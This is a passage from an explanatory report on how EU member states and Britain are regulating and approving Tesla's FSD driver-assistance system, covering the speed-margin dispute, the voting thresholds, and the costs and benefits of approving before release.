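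The public can't check most of the evidence. RDW says it has to protect commercially sensitive information, and Popa reports that Tesla asked for the safety file to stay sealed. ETSC prepared a letter urging national ministers not to accept the Dutch approval until someone other than the manufacturer had publicly answered its questions. The first question was whether anyone had independently shown that the system improves safety without introducing new risks.

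### What the other countries found

Twelve member states had accepted FSD by late November 2026, according to *Tesla (NASDAQ: TSLA) Sits Three EU Votes Short Of FSD Approval* (Prior, 2026). They are the Netherlands, Lithuania, Estonia, Denmark, Belgium, Slovenia, the Czech Republic, Croatia, Slovakia, Latvia, Finland and Italy. Some accepted it despite doubts. Just Auto reported that an Estonian official was worried about speeding but said the country had approved the system because drivers remain responsible.

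Finland's transport agency, Traficom, published the most detailed account of its concerns (Traficom, 2026). It thought the system often made safer decisions than a human driver and could reduce accidents, but it wondered whether drivers could take over quickly enough. A driver whose hands are off the wheel has to grip it first, possibly while the software is turning it, and some Teslas have an unusually shaped wheel. The agency also worried about overtaking on two-lane roads where bends and hills block the view. It noted that Tesla still described FSD as an "early access" feature that drivers must use with particular caution, so the system was approved while still unfinished.

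The biggest dispute was about speed. The version that RDW approved let drivers choose a maximum speed up to 50% above the detected limit on many roads, so the car could travel at 75 km/h on a street with a 50 km/h limit. A driver who reacts in one second and brakes hard needs about 52 metres to stop from 75 km/h, compared with 28 metres from 50 km/h. Tesla argued that drivers needed the margin when the software misread a limit, and that a car keeping to the limit could disrupt faster traffic. Traficom replied that the setting also made deliberate speeding possible.

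Tesla gave way after pressure from France, Germany and other countries. *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%* (Afonso, 2026) reports that RDW approved the lower margin on 3 November. The setting now returns to zero whenever the driver starts the car, the driver must hold the wheel at speeds above 130 km/h, and attention warnings come earlier, as Jakobi reports in *Tesla Assisted Driving*. RDW also approved "Tesla Assisted Driving" as the product's new European name.

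These changes are good evidence that outside reviewers can improve a product, but they came almost seven months after the first approval, when tens of thousands of owners were already using the product. In practice, the European rollout has gone country by country, starting with the Netherlands.

In April, ETSC's *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* (2026) warned that a closed committee meeting could approve hands-off driving across Europe within weeks, based on one country's decision. But two committee meetings passed without a vote, and the Commission moved the next from 1 December to 15 December, according to The Star's *EU postpones discussion to approve Tesla's self-driving tech* (2026).

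Approval requires at least 15 of the 27 states, with at least 65% of the population. The 12 accepting states have only about 29%. Germany's transport minister supports fast approval (Stan, *Germany backs EU approval of Tesla's driver-assistance software*, 2026). France had been among the strongest critics, but on 4 December its transport minister said it would vote in favour (Claims Journal, *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level*, 2026). If both countries joined the 12 accepting states, the total would still be only 14 states and about 62% of the population, so Tesla would need at least one more state, and Spain or Poland would be large enough.

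According to Jakobi, the national approvals expire after six months if the states reject the application. He also reports a Commission letter saying that everyone involved still considers technical changes necessary before a Europe-wide release. France has asked Tesla for closer monitoring on French roads and a prompt response to drivers' feedback, both of which a good beta test would include.

### Britain's separate law

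Britain is outside the EU's approval system and regulates automated driving under its own Automated Vehicles Act 2024. The act requires the government to set safety principles that aim for vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. A company must take legal responsibility for how its system drives. While the system is driving, the person in the driver's seat generally can't be prosecuted for its mistakes. The act also provides for independent inspectors to investigate incidents and lets ministers reserve terms such as "self-driving" for authorised vehicles.

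The government aims to have the full system in force in the second half of 2027. In June 2025 it said that companies would be able to apply for permits to run small driverless taxi and bus services from spring 2026. A Level 2 system would still need ordinary vehicle approval. Britain therefore treats supervised and driverless cars differently, as California does, but it also requires checks on Level 2 systems before release, which California does not.

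### The cost of waiting

Prior approval leads to avoidable deaths if it keeps a useful feature off the road. Tesla's European figures allow a rough estimate of the possible harm. In the ten weeks or so after the Dutch approval, FSD covered about 24 million kilometres. At that rate it would have covered about 187 million during RDW's 18-month review. After an adjustment for road type, hand-driven Teslas in Europe had about 3.4 times as many collisions per kilometre as those using FSD. If FSD caused the whole difference, it would have prevented about 50 collisions in the Netherlands during the review.

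That estimate is probably too high, because drivers may have used FSD in easy conditions, and the software was less mature when the review began. The News International's *Tesla FSD Europe approval faces safety doubts* (2026) cites a Reuters investigation that found weaker evidence for the safety benefit than Tesla claims. If there is no benefit, the delay from the review did not reduce safety.

Delays to repairs are harder to defend. According to Prior, Tesla agreed to the lower speed margin in September, but RDW approved it only in November. Part of that time may have gone into engineering and testing. Still, if Tesla had needed to wait weeks for permission to replace the faulty version 10.3 in the United States, more drivers would have experienced its sudden braking. Regulators could avoid such delays by letting a company switch off or restrict a feature immediately and tell them afterwards.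 They could still require permission for anything that adds an ability or loosens a limit. A repair that changes how the car drives would need a quick review, since it could introduce a new fault.

Detailed rules also go out of date. The European rules were written for separate systems for steering, speed and other functions, and Traficom explains that some of FSD's exemptions were needed only because a single neural network does everything. If the Union accepts FSD, adapting the rules so that all carmakers can use the same technology will take around two years. Until then, Tesla's competitors have to apply for their own exemptions or wait.

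Vaguer rules stay relevant longer but are harder to apply. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (Nolte, Brettin and colleagues, 2025) examined the UN rules for Level 3 motorway systems and the EU's rules for Level 4. Under both, a risk is unreasonable if it is higher than in "a competently and carefully driven manual vehicle", but neither defines risk. An engineer might count only injuries while an official also counts traffic violations, so they could disagree about whether the same car meets the rules.

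### The cost of acting late

Tesla did not recall Autopilot until December 2023, eight years after releasing it. NHTSA's evidence came from crashes that took years to accumulate, and its investigation lasted more than two years before the recall. Prior approval might not have prevented all those crashes, since European authorities also approved Autopilot, though with tighter limits. But an American reviewer could at least have asked in 2015 how Tesla would keep drivers watching the road.

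Harm from deliberate design choices is the easiest to prevent before release. A regulator could have rejected FSD Beta's rolling stops just by reading the specification. European officials likewise objected to the 50% speed margin without waiting for a crash.

A fault as rare as one in ten million kilometres, however, would probably not have occurred in the 1.8 million that RDW reviewed, and a longer review at the same pace would not have helped much. A regulator can find such a fault only after release, so it needs prompt crash reports, the distance driven with each version, and the power to stop a release. China requires the crash reports and the total distance, and RDW has monthly reports. ETSC also wants independent investigators to examine crashes and publish their findings, because a regulator that relies on the manufacturer's reports may miss the same problems the manufacturer did.

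Permission before release is therefore most useful when a company wants to add a capability, loosen a limit or remove the human driver, and a reviewer can examine the design and the company's plan for supervision. It is least useful for small repairs. Approval also shouldn't cover every customer at once. The authority could first approve a few thousand cars and publish the crash rate at which the next group would have to wait.
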